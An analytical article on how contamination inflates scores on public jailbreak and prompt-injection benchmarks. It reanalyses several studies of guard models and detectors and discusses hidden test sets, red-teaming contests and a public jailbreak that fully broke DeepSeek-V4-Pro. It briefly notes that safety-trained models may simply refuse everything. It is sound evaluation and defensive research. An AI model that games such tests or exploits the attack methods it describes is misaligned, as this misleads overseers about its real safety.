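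Rewording a public prompt keeps its subject, so it avoids some of the difficulty of writing a new one. If a system refuses the original but complies with a faithful paraphrase, it may have learned the original's wording. But rewording can make any prompt harder to recognise, as Golchin and Wetter's invented settings may have done, so a tester needs to reword some new prompts in the same way. If rewording lowers a system's resistance by 15 points on the public prompts and 7 on the new ones, contamination may account for the extra eight points.

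The Russian and English versions of the prompt-injection test allow a rough comparison of this kind, with translation instead of rewording. HiveTraceGuard-Pro caught 99.9% of the attacks in Russian and 88% in English, a gap of 12 points. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 90.4% and 83%, a gap of about seven points. So the English version seems harder for other guards too, and only part of the 12-point gap could come from training on the Russian prompts. That part could also arise because about 60% of HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data is in Russian.

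Paraphrase tests miss contamination that has spread beyond the original wording. If a developer trains on a public prompt and ten rewordings of it, the system may resist a tester's rewording just as well. The system's resistance to attacks making that request is then fairly broad, but the public score could still exaggerate how well it handles other requests and techniques.

A fourth comparison tests old and new models on old and new prompts. If newer models are safer in general, they should improve by similar amounts on an old public collection and a new one. A much larger improvement on the old collection would suggest that their training data included it.

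Xu and colleagues used this approach in *SoK* to check whether newer models resisted attacks better because they had been exposed to HarmBench. The newer models improved by 40.2% on HarmBench and 36.0% on a new set of prompts. The researchers also fine-tuned older models on HarmBench to imitate exposure and concluded that exposure alone couldn't account for the improvement. However, they counted Qwen2.5-7B as a pre-HarmBench model, although Alibaba released it in September 2024, about seven months after HarmBench. If an "old" model has already seen the collection, the comparison will underestimate the effect of exposure.

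A model tested on new requests may still have been trained against the attack techniques. Of the 13 techniques that Xu and colleagues tested in their main comparison, 12 date from 2023 or 2024. Developers of models released in 2025 therefore had time to train against them, which would raise resistance on both old and new requests.

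## How much inflation has been measured?

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how much a system's score changes when the test data becomes less familiar. The smallest drop was a few percentage points, and the largest was from a perfect score to zero. In every study something else changed along with familiarity, such as the style of the prompts or the kind of attack, so none of the drops directly measures contamination.

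### Public prompts against new ones

Young found the 57-point drop in Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, which labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the 145 new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. The public prompts were 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, 700 jailbreaks from two other public collections, and 500 harmless messages from OpenAssistant, a set of ordinary conversations.

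The sources that Young lists add up to 1,545 prompts, 100 more than the stated 1,445. The extra 100 are almost certainly JailbreakBench's harmless prompts. Without them, the published percentages are consistent with each other for eight of the nine guards that have separate figures (Young gives none for the tenth guard).

The public set had a much larger share of harmless prompts, which can create a gap by itself. Young reports each guard's overall accuracy on harmful and on harmless prompts, so we can estimate how many harmful prompts it caught in each set. The two middle columns below are recomputed from those figures, and they show ranges because Young doesn't say how each guard labelled the ten new harmless prompts.

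| Guard | Published drop | Public harmful prompts caught | New harmful prompts caught | All harmless prompts labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% | 91% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 points | 82–83% | 43–50% | 88% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 points | 21–22% | 19–27% | 97% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 points | 49–51% | 46–53% | 66% |

Llama Guard's published drop of 26 points disappears when only harmful prompts are compared. It was about equally bad at catching the public and the new ones, and it scored better on the public set only because that set had more harmless prompts for it to approve. Qwen3Guard's drop remains, at between 53 and 62 points. That is also too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the new prompts is about eight points.

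Young concludes that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B generalises best and recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise. The guard's small drop is weak evidence that it recognises new attacks, because a guard that labelled prompts at random would have no drop. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly labelled 49.9% of all harmful prompts and approved 12.5%, so it must have given no usable label for more than a third of them. Young found that it sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it.

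The business and research framing of many new prompts could explain much of Qwen3Guard's drop. Across all the guards, the average error rate was 96.8% on the 28 business prompts and 76.6% on the 47 research prompts, compared with 8.9% to 27.8% on JailbreakBench's categories of plain requests. But being public evidently didn't make a prompt easy for most guards, since the guards got more than half of the public jailbreaks wrong on average, although many of those had been online since 2022 or 2023.

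Some of the new prompts may not be harmful. One of Young's examples asks for ordinary safety advice about which household chemicals people should never mix. In another, a customer who missed a return deadline because of a death in the family asks for a refund. A shop might not want its chatbot to agree, but a guard built to detect dangerous content need not flag the message. Young reports that the people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another. This shows that they applied the same standard, but the guards' developers may have used a different one.

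The instructions given to the guard could also affect its score. Young tried seven sets of instructions on five of the guards. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point, so its drop probably isn't due to poorly chosen instructions. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B varied from 48.6% to 69.3%, a range more than half as large as its published drop of 38.6 points.

Young says that the experiment can't prove contamination and that the new prompts may favour styles of attack that were expected to work. Qwen3Guard clearly misses most prompts like these, which a buyer should know. But its score of 91.0% on the public prompts could come from training on them, from training on similar jailbreaks, or from their being easier to recognise. WildGuard's accuracy fell by 45.6 points, and anyone could check whether overlap was a cause because its training data has been released.

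### Leaving out a whole dataset

The classifiers' training data in Fomin's experiment is known because Fomin trained them. They take a language model's internal activity as input. The data came from 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two small or similar datasets for testing, which left 17.

Researchers usually test such a classifier with cross-validation. They shuffle all the prompts, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Every dataset then contributes to both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, they train on 16 of the 17 datasets and test on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. One of Fomin's datasets consists of office emails from the energy company Enron. A classifier tested on one of these emails has already trained on thousands of others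 in cross-validation, but on none in leave-one-dataset-out testing.

Fomin compared the two methods on four models:

| Model whose activity the classifier read | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

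The AUCs printed for the smallest model imply a gap of 16.9 points, slightly more than the published one. An eight-point gap means that, with whole datasets left out, the Llama 3.1 8B classifier ranked a malicious prompt below a harmless one in 8.8% of pairs instead of 0.4%, or about 22 times as often. A much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did no better in the same test, with an AUC of 0.910.

Six of the datasets have an official test portion, but testing on these didn't show the problem: the Llama classifier had an AUC of 0.997. Accuracy on individual datasets differed by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points between the official test and leave-one-dataset-out testing. On the Enron emails, which are all harmless, it fell from 99.2% to 82.6%. A company relying on the first figure would expect the filter to flag about one in 125 harmless office emails, but a filter that hadn't been trained on such emails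 would flag more than one in six. The two figures come from different samples of the same dataset, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Fomin's explanation is that the classifiers use dataset shortcuts, which are features that reveal which dataset a prompt came from and so help to predict its label. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier that learns to recognize Enron emails can label them harmless without detecting whether they contain an attack. This would be dangerous outside the experiment, because attackers also send emails.

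To test whether the datasets are that easy to tell apart, Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. This classifier used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many separate features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. Accuracy was 89.1% with the unprocessed activity that the main classifier used.

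Fomin's counts imply that a program could label about 90% of prompts correctly by giving each one the more common label in its dataset. Without using the prompts' text, such a program could therefore score higher in cross-validation than the main classifier did on datasets it hadn't seen, where it averaged 81.8%.

Accuracy is also inflated on datasets that contain both labels. On five datasets with a more even mix of malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy was 12.5 points lower when Fomin left the whole dataset out of training. The source of a prompt is less useful for predicting its label in these datasets, but a classifier can still learn differences between malicious and harmless prompts that are specific to one source.

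Fomin's search for duplicates found no malicious prompts shared between datasets, so copied attacks didn't raise the leave-one-dataset-out scores. This finding also means that a score can be inflated without copying between datasets, because familiar formatting and style may be enough. But the search didn't cover repeats within a dataset. If two nearly identical attempts to extract a password fell into different cross-validation folds, the classifier would effectively have been trained on the test prompt. Some of the gap may therefore come from repeated text.

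Fomin also looked for the shortcuts themselves. If w_j is the weight that the full classifier gives to feature j, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out of training, then

retention = the smallest value of w_j^(−i) ÷ w_j over all datasets i

A retention near 1 means the feature is about equally useful whichever dataset is missing. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama 3.1 8B and 22 of 50 for Gemma 3 27B. These counts depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, the share of shortcuts is 14% at a cut-off of 0.3, 28% at 0.5 and 56% at 0.7. Some shortcuts were hard to spot by other means. One feature was much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, as a real sign of an attack would be, but it kept only 3% of its weight when one particular dataset was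 missing.

Removing the 14 shortcuts from the Llama classifier changed its average AUC by only 0.1 points. Other features apparently carried the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Fomin then removed the 16 directions in the model's activity that best identify the dataset. Average accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on the LLMail emails but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent's tool-based attacks. The signals that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, which makes it hard to remove one without damaging the other. The best of the seven fixes Fomin tried improved accuracy by 0.7 points.

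### What else changes when a dataset is left out

Leaving a dataset out of training can also remove a kind of attack. Few prompts outside the Mosscap dataset try to extract a password. When Fomin left Mosscap out, accuracy on it fell from 99.5% to 79.4%, but part of that fall may be because the classifier had almost no examples of such attacks, in any style, to train on.

Fomin checked how much the other datasets of the same kind had been helping by leaving out whole categories:

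| Category | Accuracy with one dataset left out | Accuracy with the whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

For jailbreaks and indirect injections, training on other datasets from the same category made almost no difference. Either those datasets have little in common beyond their label, or the classifier didn't learn what they share. Training on either AdvBench or HarmBench, the two sets of harmful requests, did improve results on the other, which is unsurprising because HarmBench's standard requests were modelled partly on AdvBench's. This suggests that even leave-one-dataset-out testing inflates scores when two collections are related.

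The way Fomin calculated the AUC may also exaggerate the gap. Fomin combined the scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. A classifier that ranks the prompts within a dataset well but gives them all low scores will lower the combined AUC. But within the six datasets that contain both labels, the AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so the classifiers did perform poorly on some of them.

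Whether the lower score is a better forecast depends on how the filter will be used. A company that can train the filter on its own emails may get a higher score than the leave-one-dataset-out result, while one whose messages look like none of the 17 datasets may get a lower one. Results for any single kind of attack are an especially unreliable guide. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the Llama 3.1 8B classifier caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks and the Qwen3.5 2B classifier caught none.

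### From a perfect score to zero

The largest drop is in *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026), which compares the team's own small detector with several others. A widely used detector from the security company Protect AI had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had generated for the study, but 0.000 on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Neves and colleagues, who all work at a company building its own detector, interpret this as evidence that Protect AI's detector had memorised public attacks.

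A simpler explanation is that the detector wasn't designed to find what JailbreakBench tests for. According to Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, it identifies prompt injections in English and "does not detect jailbreak attacks". JailbreakBench's requests become jailbreaks only when someone adds an attack technique. A plain request for a fake doctor's note contains no instruction to override anything, so an injection detector could reasonably not flag it.

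Fomin's results for the same detector support this. It caught none of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, but it caught all of the password-extraction attempts and 73.6% of the jailbreaks, so it is better at detecting jailbreaks than its documentation suggests. It caught only 8% of indirect injections, which is a more serious failure for an injection detector than missing plain requests. These results would predict a fall to zero on plain requests whether or not the detector had memorised anything.

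The 50 generated prompts are also weak evidence of memorisation. Neves and colleagues acknowledge that the model that wrote them may have reproduced well-known attack patterns, which Protect AI's detector may have learned from public data. But a detector is supposed to recognise common patterns in newly written text. The sample is also small. By the rule of three, a detector that makes no mistakes on 50 prompts could still have a true error rate of about 6%.

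The zero for Protect AI's detector probably comes from a fixed threshold, at which it flagged almost nothing. Neves and colleagues say that they report each detector's F1 at its best threshold. On an evenly split set, flagging every prompt gives an F1 of 0.667, so no detector's best score could be lower, yet three of the eight detectors in their comparison score below that. Protect AI's detector had an AUC of 0.600 on the same requests, which is poor but slightly better than guessing.

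The F1 of Neves and colleagues' own detector also fell, from 0.923 on the generated prompts to 0.714 on JailbreakBench. At the threshold that gave 0.714, it flagged 53% of the harmless requests, so it did only a little better than a detector that flags everything. Tuning could explain part of this fall, because they chose the ensemble and its threshold using the 50 generated prompts. At the default threshold of 0.5, its F1 on those prompts was only about 0.77.

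The share of attacks a detector misses can vary widely with the kind of attack. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested Protect AI's detector and two of Meta's, fixing each one's threshold so that it flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts in one standard dataset. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. Biswas found no near-duplicates between the datasets, but the detectors may have been trained on some of those datasets. When a detector missed an attack, it almost always gave the prompt a confident "harmless" score, so a buyer couldn't identify unfamiliar attacks by looking for uncertain scores.

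A test for memorisation would compare the detector's results on public prompt injections with its results on new ones of the same kind. Neves and colleagues changed both the source and the kind of prompt, so any difference in their results could come from either change.

### Training models on HarmBench

In *SoK*, Xu and colleagues tested the effect of exposure directly by fine-tuning two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, on HarmBench. They ran 13 kinds of attack on both models before and after this training, using HarmBench's requests and a new set that they had checked for similar wording and meaning.

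Training on HarmBench lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) by 27.9 percentage points on HarmBench and by 26.1 points on the new requests. At face value, almost all of the improvement carried over to requests the model had not seen, so training on the benchmark hardly inflated the score.

However, the published results contain what looks like a copying error. The fine-tuned Qwen's results on the new requests are identical to the fine-tuned Mistral's results on HarmBench for all 13 attacks. One of the two columns is presumably wrong, and the conclusion depends on which:

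| Model | Reduction in ASR on HarmBench | Reduction in ASR on new requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.4 points | 34.1 points |

If Qwen's column is wrong, the only complete comparison left is Mistral's, in which training on HarmBench helped almost twice as much on HarmBench as on new requests. If Mistral's column is wrong, only Qwen's is left, in which training helped more on new requests. The average of 26.1 points is therefore not reliable evidence that the benefit carried over to new requests. Xu and colleagues also don't report testing the fine-tuned models on harmless prompts, so the models may just have become more likely to refuse everything.

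In the comparison described earlier, Xu and colleagues found that newer models improved on older ones by similar amounts on HarmBench and on the new requests. But the published figures compare only two newer models, OpenAI's o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They describe these two newer models as the most robust they tested. The comparison leaves out DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which were also newer. Attacks using HarmBench's requests succeeded about 62% of the time against each, as often as against the weakest older model.

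Xu and colleagues publish results on both sets of requests for nine models. The last two rows below are recomputed from all nine and exclude Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was tested only on HarmBench.

| Comparison | Improvement on HarmBench | Improvement on new requests |
|---|---|---|
| Published, two newer models against two older | 40.2 points | 36.0 points |
| Recomputed, five newer against four older | 15.2 points | 5.8 points |
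| Recomputed, with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B moved to the newer group | 18.3 points | 9.8 points |

The last row corrects the dates for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, which both came out after HarmBench. Meta released Llama 3 8B in April 2024. Whichever way these two models are counted, more than two-fifths of the improvement on HarmBench does not appear on the new requests.

The results for individual models fit this pattern. All four models that Xu and colleagues call older had a lower average ASR on the new requests than on HarmBench, by 3 to 13 points, so the new requests don't seem to be harder for models to refuse in general. Among the five newer models, the ASR rose by 8 points for Qwen2.5-Max and 9 for o1-mini, and fell by no more than 1.5 for the other three. One would expect this if some newer models had an advantage on HarmBench in particular.

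This isn't strong evidence, though, because nine models are few and single results can have a large effect. Two attacks never succeeded against Qwen2.5-Max on HarmBench but succeeded 74% and 66% of the time on the new requests. The model may have learned to recognise HarmBench's requests, or something may have gone wrong in the HarmBench runs. These two results account for about two of the nine points between the improvements of 15.2 and 5.8.

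The published tables are also inconsistent. One lists an average ASR of 51.8% for Qwen2.5 7B on the new requests, while the individual results in another average 62.2%. For Mistral on the new requests, the tables differ on only one attack, which has a success rate of 54% in the first and 2% in the second. Using the second table's figures wherever the two conflict changes the recomputed improvements to 15.6 points on HarmBench and 7.9 on the new requests, which reduces the difference between them from about nine points to about eight.

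Newer models may have gained roughly eight or nine points more on HarmBench than on new requests. One possible reason is exposure to HarmBench, and another is that developers focused on the common kinds of harm it covers, without using its text. Xu and colleagues' main conclusion is that exposure alone can't explain why the best newer models do so much better. That is still plausible, because o1-mini and Claude also did well on the new requests.

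### What each comparison isolates

These results can't be averaged into one estimate of inflation, because the comparisons changed different things.

| Study | Published result | What the comparison isolates | Main rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Accuracy 57.2 points lower on new prompts for Qwen3Guard-8B, 6.5 for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | The difference between two particular sets of prompts | Prompt style, disputed labels and, for some guards, the share of harmless prompts |
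| Fomin | AUC 8.0 to 16.5 points lower with whole datasets left out | The benefit of having trained on the same source | Missing kinds of attack, repeats within datasets, and combining scores from separate classifiers |
| Neves and colleagues | F1 down from 1.000 to 0.000 for Protect AI's detector | Very little, because the source and the kind of prompt both changed | A test outside the detector's purpose, and a fixed threshold |
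| Xu and colleagues, fine-tuning | ASR reduced by 27.9 points on HarmBench and 26.1 on new requests | The effect of training on the test itself | A probable copying error, and more refusals in general |
| Xu and colleagues, older and newer models | ASR lower by 40.2 points on HarmBench and 36.0 on new requests; 15.2 and 5.8 when recomputed | Extra improvement on HarmBench among newer models | Choice of models, wrong release dates, inconsistent tables, and different subjects |

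## How can a shared collection stay informative after it is published?

The researchers in the last section had to find or write unfamiliar prompts years after the public ones came out, and the new prompts differed from the old ones in ways other than familiarity. Anyone building a collection can avoid much of this trouble by holding some prompts back from the start, replacing prompts regularly, and recording where each one came from.

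### Hidden prompts

MLCommons gives developers practice prompts for AILuminate, its general safety benchmark, and uses a separate, hidden set for official results. Training on every practice prompt may well make a model safer, but it doesn't expose the model to the official test.

Comparing the two scores can also help show whether a model has an advantage on the practice prompts. Suppose it resists 95% of 1,000 practice prompts and 88% of 1,000 hidden ones. If the organisers divided a single pool at random, the two sets should be equally hard, which avoids the main problem with Young's new prompts. The margin of error on the difference is about 2.4 percentage points, so the seven-point gap probably comes from the developer's use of the practice prompts.

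A model's score on the hidden set can still be too high if the same people wrote both the hidden and practice sets to the same instructions, because the prompts will share subjects and phrasing that the model can learn from the practice set alone. Fomin's classifiers had this advantage on the official test portions of their training datasets, and lost it when Fomin left whole datasets out of training. To detect this advantage, organisers need some hidden prompts from a source that contributed nothing to the practice set.

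Gray Swan keeps the test items in its Frontier Hazard Tracker private "so they stay out of training data". The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks, run new models on them and publish every result under a licence that allows reuse, so outsiders can reanalyse the scores but can't read the prompts.

### What secrecy costs

Zou and colleagues published all of AdvBench, which let Mazeika and colleagues count its distinct requests and Souly and colleagues spot its confused request about eco-terrorism. A hidden set may have the same faults, but a developer whose model does badly on it cannot show that some of the prompts were harmless or badly worded.

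Organisers can let an independent reviewer read the set in confidence, or publish a random sample and replace those prompts. If reviewers find nothing wrong with 100 randomly chosen prompts, the rule of three suggests that at most about 3% of the set is faulty. Organisers can also publish a hash of the complete file before testing begins. When they release the prompts, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody changed the test after seeing the results. One hash for the whole file is better than one for each prompt, because an outsider could guess short requests and check the guesses against individual hashes.

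Testing can also expose the prompts, because a tester has to send every prompt to the developer if the model runs on the developer's servers. The developer could save the messages from the tester's account and train on them. This could happen by accident if a filter stores suspicious messages and the developer later uses them to improve the filter. A contract can forbid this, but outsiders would struggle to verify that the developer complied.

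Testers can run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers, so the developer never sees the prompts. With other models, it is safest to assume that the developer has seen a prompt once it has been used. Organisers can divide the hidden prompts at random and keep half in reserve. If the developer's next model does much better on the used half than on the reserve, the used prompts have probably leaked into its training.

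Testers sometimes reveal prompts deliberately. Timm and colleagues privately gave the affected companies full transcripts of the jailbreaks they had found. This was responsible, since the companies can now fix the weaknesses, but the same prompts will be a poor test of those companies' next models.

Secrecy also doesn't prevent a developer from submitting twenty versions of a model and announcing the best score. Organisers therefore need to limit the number of official attempts and publish how many each developer made.

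### Renewing prompts through contests

A collection goes out of date as attackers invent new techniques, even if it is kept secret. Gray Swan gets new attacks from public competitions. It has held 19 since September 2024 and paid participants more than $1 million, an average of over $50,000 per competition. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for the new version of the company's arena. Organisers must also pay to run the models and check the entries.

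A contest produces much less new material than its number of successful entries suggests. In Gray Swan's November 2026 challenge, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 157,308 of these broke a model. Only 1,179 participants succeeded, with an average of about 133 successes each. The contest lasted twelve days and included 26 models, so many successes were presumably the same attack working on several models, or small variations on a successful attack. Organisers should group similar entries before choosing test prompts from them, and should judge the cost of a contest by the number of distinct techniques it finds.

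### Generating a replacement set

A program can produce new prompts with less effort. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) start with HarmBench's 200 standard requests and run existing automated attacks on four small open models to build a large pool of finished prompts. They then rank the prompts by how many of the four models each one breaks, and keep the top 500. The search for attacks takes a lot of computation but happens only once, and every model tested afterwards gets the same prompts. When the set is no longer informative, they can rerun the program with newer models and attacks.

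On ten models not used to build the set, these prompts had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 81.8%, compared with 18.4% for HarmBench and 53.1% for 500 prompts picked at random from the same pool.

A set with a high ASR can still be poor at comparing models. Zhang and colleagues also measured separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Of the 45 pairs formed by ten models, the top 500 prompts separated 32, compared with 34 for HarmBench and 39 for the random selection. When most prompts break most models, the scores bunch together near 100%, which is as unhelpful as having every model refuse everything. For a shared test, taking the best prompt for each request in turn looks like a better choice than taking the top 500. This rule separated 38 pairs and still had an ASR of 73.3%. It also covered all 200 requests, while the top 500 covered 77.5%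 of them.

To see whether a replacement set would give similar results, the researchers generated one that shared no prompts with the original and ranked the ten models again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's tau between the two sets was 0.822, so 41 of the 45 pairs of models kept their order and four switched. This is encouraging, but some pairs were easy to order. One model had an ASR of 7.0% on the original set and another had 97.4%, and almost any set of attacks would rank those two correctly. Kendall's tau also ignores the size of the scores, so a model's ASR could be 70% on one set and 60% on the other even if the ranking stayed the same.

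The replacement set is also only partly new, because both sets use HarmBench's requests and the same attack methods. A model that had trained on HarmBench would therefore keep its advantage however often the researchers regenerated the prompts. The program can start from other requests, but someone has to write them. It also produces no harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would rank first. Zhang and colleagues say their method is "not a replacement for red-teaming" but can complement it.

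### Linking one version to the next

Suppose the best model has an attack success rate of 20% on the 2025 version of a test, and a newer model has 12% on the 2026 version. The newer model may be safer, or the 2026 prompts may be easier to resist. This ambiguity made it difficult to compare versions 0.5 and 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark.

Exam boards deal with it by repeating some questions from one year to the next. If 500 of the 1,000 prompts are in both versions, testers can compare the two models on those alone:

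| Prompts | Older model's ASR | Newer model's ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 500 in both versions | 20% | 18% |
| 500 only in the 2025 version | 20% | Not tested |
| 500 only in the 2026 version | Not tested | 6% |

The newer model's overall attack success rate is 12%, eight points lower than the older model's. On the prompts given to both models, its rate is only two points lower, with a margin of error of at most about five points. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from easier prompts.

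This method fails if developers have trained on the common prompts. The newer model would then do better on those than on the replacements, and testers would wrongly conclude that the replacements were harder. The common prompts should therefore stay hidden.

Testers can check the link by running several models older than the 2025 version on both sets of prompts, as they would when matching new prompts to old ones for difficulty. Models that fail on nearly every prompt are no use for this. Open-weight models are best, because their weights don't change and the developer can't withdraw copies that testers already have.

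Organisers could replace the oldest quarter of the prompts each year. Consecutive versions would share most of their prompts, and no prompt would stay in use for more than four years. Organisers could publish each group as they retire it, so that outsiders can inspect the prompts after a delay. Comparisons over long periods would be less precise, because they would combine several year-to-year comparisons, each with its own error. If those errors are independent and each comparison has a margin of three points, a comparison across four years has a margin of six, since the combined margin grows with the square root of the number of comparisons.

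### Recording where each prompt came from

For each prompt, a collection's files should give the source, the date it first became public, the request and attack technique, any near-duplicates, and the form in which a system would receive it. Biswas learned the importance of recording the form while testing detectors on BIPIA, the set of instructions hidden in documents. Biswas had to restart the experiment because the first version gave the detectors each instruction by itself, when in real use it would appear inside an email or table.

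Biswas later found that some of BIPIA's attacks were ordinary tasks, such as recommending a book, which a detector could reasonably let through. Because BIPIA labels its instructions by category, Biswas could remove the doubtful categories and keep the rest without anyone having to read every prompt.

Labels also let testers report results by group. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) recommends publishing the attack success rate for each family of attack strategies with every model release. It also suggests holding back a release that has become worse at resisting any of the three most important procedures or types of content.

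### Reporting a guard's results

Biswas cites an evaluation of Gate AI, a commercial detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks, as a good example of how to test a guard at a single fixed threshold. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026), who work for the detector's maker, Constellation Network, test it on 12,111 prompts from 16 public datasets. In *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard*, the company complains that developers can advertise the same F1 for their detectors while hiding the thresholds or testing on the detectors' own training data.

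Goehausen and Sousa use one threshold for all 16 datasets and allow at most 1% false positives overall. Their results show why the limit matters:

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% false positives | 95.4% | 1.0% | 97.4% |
| Highest F1 | 98.9% | 4.2% | 98.7% |

The second threshold has the better F1, but it would flag about 420 of every 10,000 harmless messages instead of 100. The extra false alarms barely affect F1 because about 73% of the test prompts are attacks. In most products attacks are rare, so users would notice the extra false alarms much more than the extra detections.

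The evaluation also gives results for individual datasets. At the stricter threshold, Gate AI caught 99.4% of AdvBench, but its F1 was 80.2% on BIPIA and 74.6% on a role-play dataset called ILION-Bench. Goehausen and Sousa also list what they didn't test, including voice and image attacks, instructions planted in an assistant's memory, and attackers who adapt to the detector. A buyer with a voice assistant can see from this list that the headline score doesn't cover voice attacks.

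Other parts of the evaluation are weaker. The main scores come from a random split of the prompts, so near-duplicates could be on both sides of the split. Goehausen and Sousa also ran a split that keeps near-duplicates together and a test that leaves out whole datasets, but only as side checks. They also say they chose the strict threshold using the same held-out predictions they then scored, so the false-positive rate could be higher on new messages. The rate did rise in Biswas's experiment, where Protect AI's detector flagged far more than the intended 1% of harmless documents in a new dataset.

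Gate AI came first on eight of the datasets, but the comparison favours it. When Goehausen and Sousa tested it on part of a dataset, it had already trained on other parts of it, while some competitors may never have trained on that dataset. They treat other companies' self-reported scores as upper limits because of possible training overlap, and the same caution applies to Gate AI's own scores. They say only that public injection datasets almost certainly appear in the training data of the language models underlying modern detectors, and they don't estimate how much of each test Gate AI had seen. Oblakov and colleagues' counts for HiveTraceGuard-Pro are much more useful.

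A good report could put most of this information in one small table. The example below uses invented numbers for a guard whose threshold was set in advance to flag 1% of a separate sample of ordinary messages.

| Test prompts | Number | Groups of near-duplicates | Overlap with training data | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, public since 2023 | 400 | 150 | 35% | 97% |
| Jailbreaks, public since 2023 | 400 | 60 | 20% | 90% |
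| Jailbreaks, written in 2026 | 300 | 200 | None found | 71% |
| Injections, from a dataset left out of training | 200 | 120 | None found | 48% |
| Ordinary harmless messages | 1,000 | 950 | None found | 1.2% |
| Harmless messages that look harmful | 300 | 280 | None found | 9% |

The guard caught 81% of all the attacks, but this average combines 93.5% of the old prompts with 62% of the new ones. The 48% matters most to someone protecting an email assistant. The 90% for old jailbreaks is also less precise than it looks. If all the prompts in a group succeed or fail together, and the groups are of similar size, its margin of error is nearly eight points instead of three. The same layout works for a chat model if the last column gives the attack success rate for attacks and the refusal rate for harmless prompts.

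### What a fully public set can still show

A model that fails on a well-known attack has a weakness that anyone can exploit, whatever it was trained on. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, refused every harmful request in its plain form, but that the unchanged public jailbreak for its predecessor worked 100% of the time in every subject tested, including weapons and cyberattacks. The researchers estimate that an attacker would need about 15 minutes to use it.

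FAR.AI didn't need hidden prompts to show that the jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's model. Possible contamination doesn't weaken this result, because if DeepSeek did train the model on the jailbreak, the training failed. DeepSeek also can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

Passing a public set of adversarial prompts is much weaker evidence about a model than failing it, and it gets weaker as developers block the prompts in the set. Suppose half of all models have a serious weakness. If 90% of those models fail the set and every sound model passes, a model that passes has only a 9% chance of having a serious weakness. If developers block the exact prompts without fixing the underlying problem, and only 30% of the weak models then fail, that chance rises to 41%. In both cases, a model that fails has a serious weakness, provided somebody has checked the judge's verdicts.

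Timm and colleagues use this asymmetry in FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of the listed attacks reliably produces usable help with cyberattacks or weapons capable of mass casualties. They say passing doesn't guarantee security, but a model that fails lacks defences that other companies already use and have described publicly. The standard is achievable, since the tests found no universal jailbreaks for the two models that did best on the leaderboard or for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

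Developers can also train on these attacks, and Timm and colleagues suggest that developers generate millions of combinations to improve their safeguards. There are too many combinations to block one by one, so a model that resists them must have learned something more general, though it may only have learned to recognise the building blocks. Timm and colleagues plan to add new attacks as attackers and defenders develop new tools.
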